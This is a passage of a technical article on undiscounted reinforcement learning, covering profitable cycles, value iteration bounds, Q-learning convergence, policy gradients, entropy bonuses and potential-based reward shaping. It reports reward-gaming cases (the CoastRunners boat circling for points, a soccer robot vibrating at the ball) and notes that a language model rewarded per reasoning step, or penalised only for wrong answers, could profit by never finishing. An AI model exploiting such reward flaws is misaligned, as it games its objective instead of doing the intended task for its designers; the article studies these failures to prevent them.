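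| Sweep | Lower bounds for A and B | Upper bounds, cycle intact | Upper bounds, cycle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 52, 50 | 52, 50 |
| 1 | 2, 10 | 52, 50 | 52, 10 |
| 2 | 12, 10 | 52, 50 | 12, 10 |

Even with the cycle intact, the interval is correct, and its width of 40 shows that the planner doesn't yet know the answer. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), which considers two-player games, argues that any remedy has to identify the best exit from the component. A planner could apply this idea to the two rooms without merging them. It would lower B's upper bound to 10, the most that any exit offers.

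Interval iteration guarantees its accuracy but can be slow. For the door that opens once in ten million attempts, the upper bound is 1 from the start, but the lower bound after k sweeps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ᵏ. The lower bound takes about 138 million sweeps to come within 10⁻⁶ of 1, whereas the usual rule stopped after one sweep.

*Sound Value Iteration* obtains tighter bounds from two quantities that it computes for each state: the probability of having reached the goal within k steps, and the probability of still being undecided. Call them reach and stay. Suppose there is no choice of action, and let u be the highest true value among the undecided states. In the state that has this value, u is at most reach + stay × u, because after k undecided steps the agent can't be in a state worth more than u. Rearranging gives

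u ≤ reach/(1 − stay).

The state with the highest value is unknown, so the planner uses the largest of these ratios over all undecided states as its upper bound. The smallest ratio is a lower bound by the same argument. For the door, reach is 10⁻⁷ and stay is 1 − 10⁻⁷ after one sweep, so both bounds are exactly 1 and the planner can stop. The paper extends the method to problems with choices and to expected rewards. In an end component, however, stay can remain 1, which leaves the ratio undefined, so the planner must still handle the component first.

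## What goes wrong in reinforcement learning?

A planner can search its model for profitable cycles before it relies on the Bellman equation, but a reinforcement learning agent has no model to search. It takes an action, observes one reward and the next state, and adjusts its estimates or policy. It can detect that it has returned to a state, but a single lap is weak evidence about the value of a cycle. In the lottery with w = 1, a lap through the winning room gives a reward of 1, although the average reward per draw is −1/3.

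For some tasks, an agent only needs to detect when it revisits a state. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) describes an agent that remembers only which states it has visited since its last reward. Whenever it revisits a state, it picks a random action and stores it as its new policy for that state. In the two rooms, if only the exit counts as a reward, an agent that starts out circling soon revisits B, tries the exit and keeps that choice.

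Ameloot and Van den Bussche prove that the policy eventually stops changing in every task they call reducible, provided the agent keeps exploring all its options. The test for reducibility starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state that has an action whose possible outcomes are all already in the set. The task is reducible if the set eventually includes every state. A door that opens with probability 1/1,000 fails the test, because a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, in a state not yet in the set. The method also doesn't use the size of rewards, so it finds a way to the goal but not necessarily the best one.

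### Undiscounted Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does take the size of rewards into account. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the best total the agent can collect after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards what the agent has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The step size α is between 0 and 1. A small α averages over many random outcomes, while α = 1 replaces the old estimate.

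Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values without discounting if every policy is proper. They also converge under the weaker assumptions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (some policy is proper, and every improper one loses without limit), but for this result Tsitsiklis had to assume that the estimates stay bounded. Both results require the estimate at the goal to start at 0 and the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. For each action, the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out.

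Boundedness needs a separate argument because the undiscounted update may not be a contraction, so it may not pull large estimates back. Tsitsiklis proved boundedness for tasks in which no reward is positive and no initial estimate is above 0. The estimates then never rise above 0. They also can't fall without limit. The maximum in the update is at least the estimate for the action that some fixed proper policy would take, and the update for a fixed proper policy is a contraction. This proof doesn't cover the two rooms with b = −3, because moving from A to B earns 2. Tsitsiklis also suggested forcing the estimates back into a chosen range whenever they leave it, but the designer then has to know a range that contains the correct values.

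*On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2012) proves that, under the usual assumptions for these problems, the estimates stay bounded with probability 1 without any such intervention, which completes Tsitsiklis's proof. *Q-learning and policy iteration algorithms for stochastic shortest path problems* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2012) also gives convergent methods that combine Q-learning with policy iteration.

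Tsitsiklis calls a negative expected reward on every cycle "pretty much necessary" for a well-posed shortest-path problem on a graph without random moves. The two rooms with b = −2 have a best total even though they don't meet this condition, but Q-learning may never find it. If the estimates start at the false solution, 52 for A and 50 for going back from B, every observed reward is consistent with them, so circling never changes them.

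With b = −1, the estimates grow without limit, but the growth can be hard to see. Suppose the estimates are 12 for A and 11 for going back, and the agent then circles with a step size of 1/k on lap k. After a million laps, the estimates are only about 20 and 19, although the agent has collected a total reward of a million. The estimates grow by roughly half the sum of the step sizes, and the sum of 1/k grows only logarithmically. A nearly flat curve of estimates therefore doesn't prove that the best total is finite.

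A learner that represents uncertainty about its estimates can have a related problem. Ho and colleagues compute a probability distribution over the possible values of Q, given the observed rewards. When rewards are not random, they relax the requirement that Q satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, to make sampling easier. They show that the relaxed distribution can give substantial probability to improper policies, which the exact distribution rules out.

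The two rooms with b = −3 show how this can happen. If going back looks best in B, the two moves require Q(A) − Q(back) = 2 and Q(back) − Q(A) = −3, which contradict each other. But if each equation may be off by 0.5, a difference of 2.5 satisfies both, whether the estimates are 52.5 and 50 or 1,052.5 and 1,050. The data can't distinguish between these levels, so only the learner's prior beliefs limit the estimates.

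### Regret when a cycle is free

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects over K attempts at a task than the best policy would. In a task with a goal, an attempt ends only when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent can follow a cycle with a total reward of 0, it may repeat the cycle forever without adding to its regret or starting its next attempt.

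Suppose all rewards are zero or negative, and call the size of a negative reward its cost. If every step has a cost of at least c > 0, a limit on the total cost also limits the number of steps. For example, if c = 0.01, an agent whose total cost is at most 500 has taken at most 50,000 steps. This argument fails if some steps have zero cost, so regret bounds are usually proved by either assuming a positive minimum cost or adding a small δ to the cost of every step.

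The charge can be small enough to have little effect on the regret. If the best proper policy takes N steps on average, the charge adds δNK to its total cost over K attempts. Setting δ = 1/(NK) keeps this addition at 1, however many attempts there are. But a charge this small greatly weakens the limit on the number of steps, which is the total charged cost divided by δ. With N = 20 and K = 1,000, the charge is 0.00005, and a total charged cost of 500 allows up to ten million steps.

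### Policy gradients without discounting

Q-learning finds values first and derives a policy from them, whereas policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, repeatedly changing them in the direction that increases the policy's value. Most convergence proofs for policy gradient methods assume γ < 1, although much recent training of language models uses γ = 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* addresses the case γ = 1 under the assumption described earlier, that total gains and total losses are both finite for every policy.

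Even with this assumption, the value can jump as the policy changes, and its gradient can be zero at policies that aren't the best. The paper shows both problems in one example. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move on for a reward of −1, after which it gets no more rewards. Staying for ever is best and is worth 0. But if the agent moves on with any probability p > 0 at each step, it will eventually do so, and the value is −1. Because the value is flat for all p > 0 and jumps to 0 only at p = 0, following the gradient can't lead the agent to the best policy. With discounting, the value is −p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which has no jump and always rises as p falls. At γ = 0.99, it is about −0.5 for p = 0.01 and −0.01 for p = 0.0001.

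In the second state, staying gives a reward of 0 and moving on gives a reward of 1. The two actions have equal value, as they do for a planner with correct values, so a method that learns the values perfectly may still stay for ever and collect no reward.

Both problems occur only when a policy gives some action a probability of exactly zero. Neural-network policies usually end in a softmax layer, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of a score, and therefore positive. All such policies allow the same transitions between states. In a finite model, the possible transitions alone determine which states are recurrent, so these policies all have the same recurrent states. The matrix T of transitions between transient states then varies smoothly with the policy, and so does the value (I − T)⁻¹r.

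This restriction can lower the best achievable value. In the first state, every softmax policy is worth −1, although the best policy is worth 0. The paper proves that no such gap exists if all rewards are nonnegative. In the second state, for example, every policy with p > 0 is worth 1.

### Counting visits before the agent settles

The usual formula for the policy gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, with later visits discounted, and multiplies by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to 1. At γ = 1, the factor is 0, and the expected number of visits to a recurrent state is infinite. The paper therefore defines the transient visitation measure δ(s), which is the expected number of visits to s, counting only transitions between transient states. From a starting state s₀, it is the entry for s₀ and s in the matrix (I − T)⁻¹. This is always finite, and it is enough because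 recurrent states contribute no reward under the finiteness assumption. The gradient is

∇V = Σ over s of δ(s) Σ over a of ∇π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected total after taking a and then following π.

The two rooms violate the assumption, because an agent that never leaves has infinite gains and losses, but the formula still works when the agent leaves B with a fixed probability p > 0. It visits B 1/p times on average. Leaving is worth 10, and going back is worth (2 + b)/p more than that. The derivative of the value with respect to p is therefore

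(1/p) × (−(2 + b)/p) = −(2 + b)/p²,

which agrees with differentiating the expected total, 12 + (1/p − 1)(2 + b).

| b | Derivative at p = 0.1 | Derivative at p = 0.01 | Effect of following the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −100 | −10,000 | p falls towards 0 and the value grows without limit |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | p doesn't change |
| −3 | 100 | 10,000 | p rises towards 1 |

With b = −1, the incentive to circle gets stronger the longer the agent already circles. The finiteness assumption excludes this case.

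### How fast the policies improve

Projected policy gradient, one of two algorithms the paper analyses, takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest policy that gives every action a probability of at least α. After k steps, its shortfall from the best such policy is at most a constant divided by k. The constant depends on the number of states and actions and can be large. A smaller α allows a better final policy.

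Natural policy gradient with a softmax policy doesn't need a minimum probability. In each state, it multiplies the probability of action a by exp(ηQ^π(s, a)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a constant η, the method's shortfall from the best value that such policies can approach is also at most proportional to 1/k. If η increases at a suitable rate, the bound on the shortfall shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. These rates don't depend directly on the number of states or actions.

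These results require exact values of Q^π. For estimating them from samples, the paper assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action. The number of samples needed depends on the transient half-life, the smallest number of steps after which the agent has at most a 50% chance of still being in a transient state, wherever it started. In the two rooms, the half-life is 138 steps if the agent leaves B with probability 1%, and 1,386 steps if it leaves with probability 0.1%. The bound on the number of samples for estimating Q^π grows with the cube of the half-life, so it is about 1,000 times as large for the second policy.

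The paper tests the algorithms on two small grid worlds, a 4 × 4 frozen lake and a 3 × 7 cliff walk, with nonnegative rewards. Natural policy gradient with increasing steps converges fastest. Projected policy gradient stops short of the best value, but gets closer as α falls from 0.1 to 0.01. These experiments use a separate probability for every state and action, so they don't test the theory on neural networks. The paper leaves open the extensions to policies with too few parameters to represent every possible choice and to softmax policy gradient without the natural-gradient correction.

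### One reward at the end of an output

A language model that gets a single finite reward at the end of its answer meets the finiteness assumption, because even a policy that never finishes can't collect more than that one reward. The paper's two examples are training from human feedback and training on answers that a program can check.

If the model is instead rewarded for each step of its reasoning, the assumption can fail. With a reward of 0.1 per approved step, a model that keeps producing approved steps and never finishes earns an infinite total reward. The state never recurs, because each step adds to the text, but the model can still repeat the kind of step that earns a reward. A length limit makes the total finite, but with a limit of 1,000 steps the model can still earn 100 from steps alone, which may far exceed the reward for a correct answer.

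A single final reward can still have an unintended optimum. If the reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an unfinished one, a model that can't solve the problem maximises its reward by never finishing. The same thing happens in the first state of the example above, where every softmax policy has value −1 but staying for ever has value 0. With a length limit, the designer also has to choose the reward for an unfinished answer.

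### What step limits do

Training runs usually end after a fixed number of steps. This bounds the total reward but, as in backward induction, makes the value of a state depend on how many steps remain. If the agent doesn't observe the remaining time, it learns a single value for each state, regardless of how many steps are left.

A learner can make this worse by treating the limit as the end of the task. The update normally adds the estimated value of the next state to the reward. That value is 0 when the task really ends, but if the limit only interrupts the task, the next state still has a value, and setting it to 0 biases the estimate.

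Consider a controller that earns 1 per step for balancing a pole and never drops it. Training stops each run after 500 steps, and the learner uses a single estimate V for all upright positions. If it treats the stop as an ending, one update in 500 omits the future, so the estimate settles where

V = 1 + γ × (499/500) × V.

| γ | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 83.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 334 |
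| 1 | infinite | 500 |

The mistake has the same effect as adding a 1-in-500 chance at each step that the task ends. At γ = 1, it also hides that the objective is unbounded.

In a task with a goal, the same mistake can reward stalling. The delivery robot gets −1 for every step it drives and −20 for finishing. If training stops after 10 steps and the learner counts the stop as an ending, driving until then totals −10, which is better than −20, so the robot never delivers. If the learner instead adds the estimated value of the next state at the cut-off, the estimate for driving keeps falling by 1 until it is below −20, and delivering becomes the better choice.

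If the time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a clock, the cut-off is a true ending, and the agent should observe the time left. If the limit only makes training more convenient, the learner should continue the estimate beyond it. However, this does not repair an objective with a profitable cycle, and with b = −1 it makes the estimates grow without bound again.

Ignoring rewards after ten half-lives changes the result very little, because by then the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of still being in a transient state. For the policy that leaves B with probability 1%, ten half-lives are 1,380 steps.

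### Training on one objective and scoring another

Many researchers train an agent on discounted reward and then report its total undiscounted reward, but the best policies for the two can differ. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent moves from a first state to a second for a reward of −1. From there it can finish for −1 or go back for γ, the discount factor. Each lap adds γ − 1, which is negative, so circling for ever gives an undiscounted total of −∞. But circling has a higher discounted total from the first state than finishing does, −1 compared with −1 − γ.

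Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ doesn't help, however close it is to 1, but this is because the reward for going back in the example changes with γ. If the reward stays at 0.9, finishing becomes the better choice once γ² + γ exceeds 1.9, which means γ above about 0.966. A high enough γ works for a fixed finite task like this one, but the example does show that no single γ works for every task.

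They also derive an upper bound on how much total reward the discounted policy loses. One of its terms is proportional to L(1 − γ), where L is the length of the longest possible run, and better training can't reduce this term. When the agent can circle forever, L is infinite and so is the bound, though this doesn't show that the actual loss is large.

Their first remedy is to change the value that the learner assigns to the end of the task, which is normally 0. Suppose every step earns the same reward r, and the end has value E. A run of m steps then has the discounted total

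r/(1 − γ) + γᵐ × (E − r/(1 − γ)).

Longer runs are better if E is below r/(1 − γ), and shorter runs are better if E is above it. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100.

Yin and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it balances a pole, and Acrobot, where it loses 1 for every step until it swings a jointed arm high enough. They trained two algorithms, A2C and DQN, for 3,000 episodes of at most 500 steps each, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In CartPole, A2C reached the 500-step limit with E = 0 but dropped the pole within ten steps with E = 100.1. In Acrobot, both algorithms finished in under 100 steps with E = 0 but never reached the goal with E = −100.1.

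Changing E can also correct a mismatch between total and discounted reward. In a random ten-state task, the agent earned between 0.1 and 0.2 for each ordinary step and 20 for ending. Never ending gives the highest total, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted rewards from all future ordinary steps add up to only between 10 and 20, so a discounted agent prefers to end. When Yin and colleagues set E to a large negative number, both algorithms learned to avoid the end and continued to the limit.

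Their second remedy changes the rewards in the training data. It sorts past runs by total reward and assigns the lowest discounted return to the run with the lowest total, the second lowest to the next run, and so on. Among runs with higher totals, it also enforces a minimum slope, so that a higher total always gives a clearly higher discounted return. It then spreads the correction evenly over the rewards in each run. The remedy matters most when γ is low, because runs with very different totals can then have almost the same discounted return. At γ = 0.97, for example, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0000002.

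This method was tested with the DQN, SAC and TD3 algorithms on simulated landing and walking tasks. Each experiment used one million updates and five seeds, and the corrections began halfway through. At γ = 0.97, the final total rewards were as follows, with standard deviations.

| Task | Algorithm | Minimum slope 0.1 | Minimum slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | TD3 | 3,470 ± 548 | 3,041 ± 719 |
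| Walker2D | SAC | 2,956 ± 759 | 2,692 ± 362 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | TD3 | 230 ± 21 | 232 ± 34 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | SAC | 218 ± 40 | 164 ± 90 |

These figures show how much the results depend on the minimum slope. The paper reports the improvement over ordinary training only as learning curves, which show that the corrections improved performance in every experiment at γ = 0.97. With runs of up to 8,000 steps, the corrected version at γ = 0.99 also outperformed ordinary training at γ = 0.999. The paper attributes this partly to the networks' difficulty fitting discounted returns above 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

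The results suggest that the mismatch is a practical problem, but correcting it makes the objective harder to analyse. The correction depends on the whole run, so the same move from the same state can earn different rewards in different runs. With the corrected rewards, the problem is no longer an MDP on the original states, so the usual guarantees for the Bellman equation don't apply.

### When an entropy bonus pays for the cycle

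Some algorithms reward the agent for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration. At each step they add a bonus of τ times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s). The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses evenly among n actions. Without discounting, the agent can collect this bonus every time it goes around a loop of states.

Suppose b = −3, so that each lap loses 1, and that B has two doors back to A with identical rewards. An agent that never leaves and picks a door at random earns an entropy bonus of τ ln 2 per lap. Its net gain per lap is −1 + τ ln 2, which is positive when τ > 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

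The Bellman equation with the bonus gives the exact limit. If the actions in a state have values q₁, q₂ and so on, the best mixture of expected value and entropy is worth τ ln Σ exp(qᵢ/τ), and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(qᵢ/τ). Leaving B is worth 10, and each door is worth −3 + V(A) = V(B) − 1. With x = exp(V(B)/τ), the equation becomes

x = exp(10/τ) + 2 exp(−1/τ) × x.

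The equation has a positive solution only if 2 exp(−1/τ) < 1, which means τ < 1/ln 2. This is the spectral-radius condition for a 1×1 matrix. When it holds, the agent leaves with probability p = 1 − 2 exp(−1/τ).

| τ | Probability of leaving B | Average visits to B | Total reward from A without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
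| 1.4 | 0.02 | 47.8 | −34.8 | 17.4 |
| 1/ln 2 or more | none is best | – | – | unbounded |

At τ = 1/ln 2, the bonus from choosing between the doors offsets the reward lost on each lap, and the agent also earns a bonus for its uncertainty about when to leave. The total is 12 plus a term that grows like τ ln(1/p) as p approaches 0, so it has no upper limit. Even when τ is below 1/ln 2, the bonus can greatly change what the agent does. At τ = 1.4, the policy that maximises the total loses 34.8 in actual reward.

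With only one door, the factor is exp(−1/τ), which is below 1 for every τ, so the total stays bounded. Adding a second, identical door can therefore make the objective unbounded. The limit on the bonus weight τ also scales with the rewards. If each lap loses only 0.01, a weight of about 0.0144 is enough to make the objective unbounded.

The entropy bonus can turn a cycle's negative total reward positive because it includes a constant reward at each step. In a state with n actions, the entropy equals ln n minus the non-negative Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the uniform distribution. The bonus therefore adds τ ln n per step and subtracts a penalty for diverging from uniform. Penalising divergence from a reference policy without adding the constant can't make a negative total positive, because the penalty never increases the reward. Discounting also limits the total bonus to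 at most τ ln n/(1 − γ) for states with up to n actions.

An entropy bonus can also violate the finiteness assumption behind the undiscounted policy gradient results. If the agent keeps choosing at random between two actions in a recurrent state, it collects a bonus on every visit forever, even if every ordinary reward is 0. The designer therefore has to stop the bonus at the goal.

### Diverging estimates in a bounded task

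Learned values can also grow without limit when the objective is bounded. This can happen when the learner doesn't store a separate estimate for every state. Suppose state x always leads to state y, y leads to the end, and every reward is 0, so all true values are 0. The learner has one parameter w and estimates the value of x as w and the value of y as 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values.

If the agent learns only from the move from x to y, it compares w with γ × 2w and changes w by

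α(2γw − w) = α(2γ − 1)w.

For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates an initial error of 1 has grown to about 2,200. Each update raises the estimate for x but raises the estimate for y by twice as much, so the gap between them widens. If the agent also learns equally often from the move from y to the end, each of those updates changes w by −4αw, which more than cancels the growth. The error grows because of the combination of a shared parameter, estimates based on other estimates, and data that doesn't match how often the agent visits each state.

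Discounting keeps the objective bounded. It doesn't prevent this kind of divergence but does make it easy to recognise. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy has a value above 100, so an estimate of 500 must be wrong.

Without discounting, there may be no such bound to compare with, but the designer can run the learned policy with longer and longer step limits. If the policy's average total reward keeps rising in proportion to the limit, the agent has found a profitable cycle, and a better learning algorithm would only exploit it more reliably. If the totals level off while the estimates keep growing, the fault is probably in the learning method. This test can miss a profitable cycle that the agent hasn't found yet.

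Small problems allow a sharper test, because Q-learning can store a separate estimate for each state and action in a table. Yu and Bertsekas showed that these estimates stay bounded under the two assumptions. If they grow without limit even though the step sizes are suitable and the cut-off is handled correctly, then either no policy is proper or some improper policy doesn't lose without limit.

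## How do designers create profitable cycles, and how can they prevent them?

Designers often create profitable cycles by adding rewards meant to help the agent learn. An agent rewarded only at the goal learns nothing until it first gets there by chance, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called shaping. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) compares this to teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The trainer can stop rewarding the early stages once the dog has mastered them, but a learning algorithm usually works with one fixed reward function, so the agent can go back and collect an early reward again.

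### Rewards for approaching, touching and scoring

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward when it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

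Suppose the bicycle earns a reward of 1 for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle of radius 50 metres, the distance to the goal falls by 100 metres on one half of the lap and rises by 100 metres on the other. Each lap therefore earns 100, although the bicycle ends it no closer to the goal.

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for every move to the right. In the last row of the table, the designer also subtracts 3 for every move to the left.

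| Reward | Move right | Move left | Right and back | Direct route from the far left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving right | 2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Bonus of 3, and charge of 3 for moving left | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus alone, the first two positions have the same rewards as the two rooms with b = −1, and the agent's best policy is to shuttle between them. The penalty for moving left restores the cycle's original value.

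Parr describes a soccer robot with a similar fault. Its designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for getting the ball, so the robot "vibrated" next to the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. Reducing the reward for touching the ball is a weak remedy. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot scores, which earns 1 and ends the run. If the robot can touch the ball on every second step, it can make 500 touches, so each must be worth less than 0.002 for a goal to be the better choice. A reward that small gives an untrained robot little guidance, and a longer run would require an even smaller one.

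In OpenAI's 2016 experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent showed the same behaviour without any added reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The designers had assumed that a high score would require finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. A step limit bounds the score, but circling can still be the best policy.

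### Imitation rewards that are always positive

A designer who doesn't want to write a reward function can have the agent learn one from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step comes from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives a reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common reward is −ln(1 − D), which is positive for every D above 0.

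Suppose the expert finishes a task in 10 steps, and an agent copies it so well that D = 0.5 throughout. The agent earns 0.69 per step, or 6.9 in total. Another agent loiters near the goal, where the classifier gives its steps D = 0.1. It earns only 0.105 per step, but after 66 steps its total exceeds the first agent's. With γ = 0.99, loitering forever is worth 10.5 and finishing is worth 6.6. The agent gains by loitering, even though the classifier correctly rates it as unlike the expert, because even a low rating adds to the total.

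The alternative reward ln D is negative for every D below 1, so it has the opposite fault of favouring episodes that end early. Copying the expert perfectly for 10 steps now gives −6.9, while an agent that crashes on its first step, with D = 0.1, gets only −2.3. The difference, ln D − ln(1 − D), can take either sign and is 0 at D = 0.5, but a loop of steps that the classifier rates at 0.6 still earns 0.41 per step.

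The first two rewards fail because they treat the end of a run as worth 0, which is the worst possible reward under one formula and the best under the other. The designer can instead keep scoring the agent after the end by adding a "finished" state to both the expert's demonstrations and the agent's runs. If D stays at 0.5 in that state, an agent that copies the expert collects 0.69 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, this gives a discounted total of 69, compared with 10.5 for loitering.

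### Why the extra reward cancels

The charge for moving left in Klassen's example is a case of potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, γ = 1 and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

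[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. With γ = 1, a cycle starts and ends at the same potential, so its extra rewards add up to 0. This kind of shaping therefore can't create or remove a profitable cycle. For example, two rooms with b = −1 in the original reward still have a cycle worth +1.

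With γ < 1 and bounded potentials, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0 in a run that never ends, so shaping adds exactly −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes this as a guarantee that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. A single lap of n steps can still have a positive discounted sum, (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), if Φ(s) is negative. But the total shaping reward from s onward is −Φ(s) whether or not the agent takes the lap, so the lap gives no advantage.

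Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and Klassen gives the main step. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the best values Q*(s, a), and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the same action remains best. The identity also holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped problem is equally close to optimal for the original one.

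Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. The argument is short for γ = 1. Suppose the extra rewards on some cycle add up to c > 0. In a task where each lap originally earns −c/2 and stopping earns 0, the agent should stop, but the extra reward makes each lap earn c/2, so circling looks best. Now suppose that the extra rewards add up to 0 on every cycle, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Choose a reference state and let Φ(s) be the total extra reward collected on the way from there to s. This total is the same for every route, because each route forms a cycle with the same way back. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is therefore Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a difference of potentials.

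This converse applies to shaping that must be safe in every task. The set of changes that preserve the best policies of one particular task can be larger, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises that set in full. In the two rooms with b = −3, a designer could add 0.5 to the move from A to B without a matching penalty. A lap would still lose 0.5, and leaving at once would still be best. But the designer must know the cycle's value to be sure of this.

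### Conditions on the end of the task

According to Klassen's slides, Ng and colleagues add conditions for γ = 1. The task must have an end state where rewards stop, and every policy must be proper (certain to reach that state). The formula for the values also requires Φ = 0 at the end state.

The two rooms don't meet the second condition because the agent can circle forever, so shaping can change which policy is best. With b = −2, the potentials Φ(A) = 52, Φ(B) = 50 and Φ(end) = 0 are a false solution of the Bellman equation. If they are used for shaping, moving from A to B gives 2 + 50 − 52 = 0, going back gives −2 + 52 − 50 = 0, and leaving gives 10 − 50 = −40. Leaving at once brings 12 in the original task and beats circling, but in the shaped task it brings −40, which is worse than the 0 from circling.

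The telescoping sum explains the reversal. An agent that leaves ends at potential 0, so shaping lowers its total by 52. An agent that circles is always in a room with a high potential, so it never takes the loss that comes from ending at 0. With b = −3 the reversal can't happen, because shaping changes the running total by a bounded amount, so a total that falls to −∞ without shaping also falls to −∞ with it.

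If a task has several end states, they must all have the same potential. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 10 and another gives 9, and the designer sets their potentials to 0 and 5. With γ = 1, the second exit now brings 4 more than the first, so the agent takes the worse exit.

When γ < 1, the common potential must be 0. If it is 100 and γ = 0.99, ending after 10 steps adds 90.4 to the discounted total, while ending after 100 steps adds 36.6. This gives the agent an extra incentive to finish early, and a potential of −100 would give it one to delay. A training run that stops after a fixed number of steps causes the same problem if the learner treats the cut-off as an ending, because γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total.

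### A missing γ pays a wage

Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes skip the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though they discount the rewards. The difference from the correct formula is

[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

At every step, the agent therefore receives a bonus of (1 − γ) times the potential of the state it enters. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent is in a room with a potential of 50. It can wait and receive a reward of 0, or leave and receive a reward of 10. The end state has a potential of 0.

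| Reward | Each step of waiting | Waiting forever | Leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shaping with γ | −0.5 | −50 | −40 |
| Shaping without γ | 0 | 0 | −40 |

With the correct formula, both totals fall by 50, so the total for leaving is still 10 higher than the total for waiting. If the formula omits γ, an agent that waits forever gets an extra 0.5 per step, which is worth 50, so it never leaves.

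Over an endless run, the discounted sum of the extra rewards from leaving out γ is a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits, so it can't exceed the highest potential. If the potentials differ by much less than the policies' values do, leaving out γ may not change which policy is best.

The sign of the potential also matters. In the *Goal* environments of Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for learning agents, the progress reward is the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, times a constant. The agent loses reward when it retreats, which fixes the fault in the bicycle reward, but the difference omits γ. The potential is minus the distance, so with a constant of 1 and γ = 0.99, omitting γ adds a penalty of 1 per step at a distance of 100 and almost nothing near the goal. This penalty encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly, whereas a positive potential would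 have rewarded it for staying where it was.

### Choosing a potential

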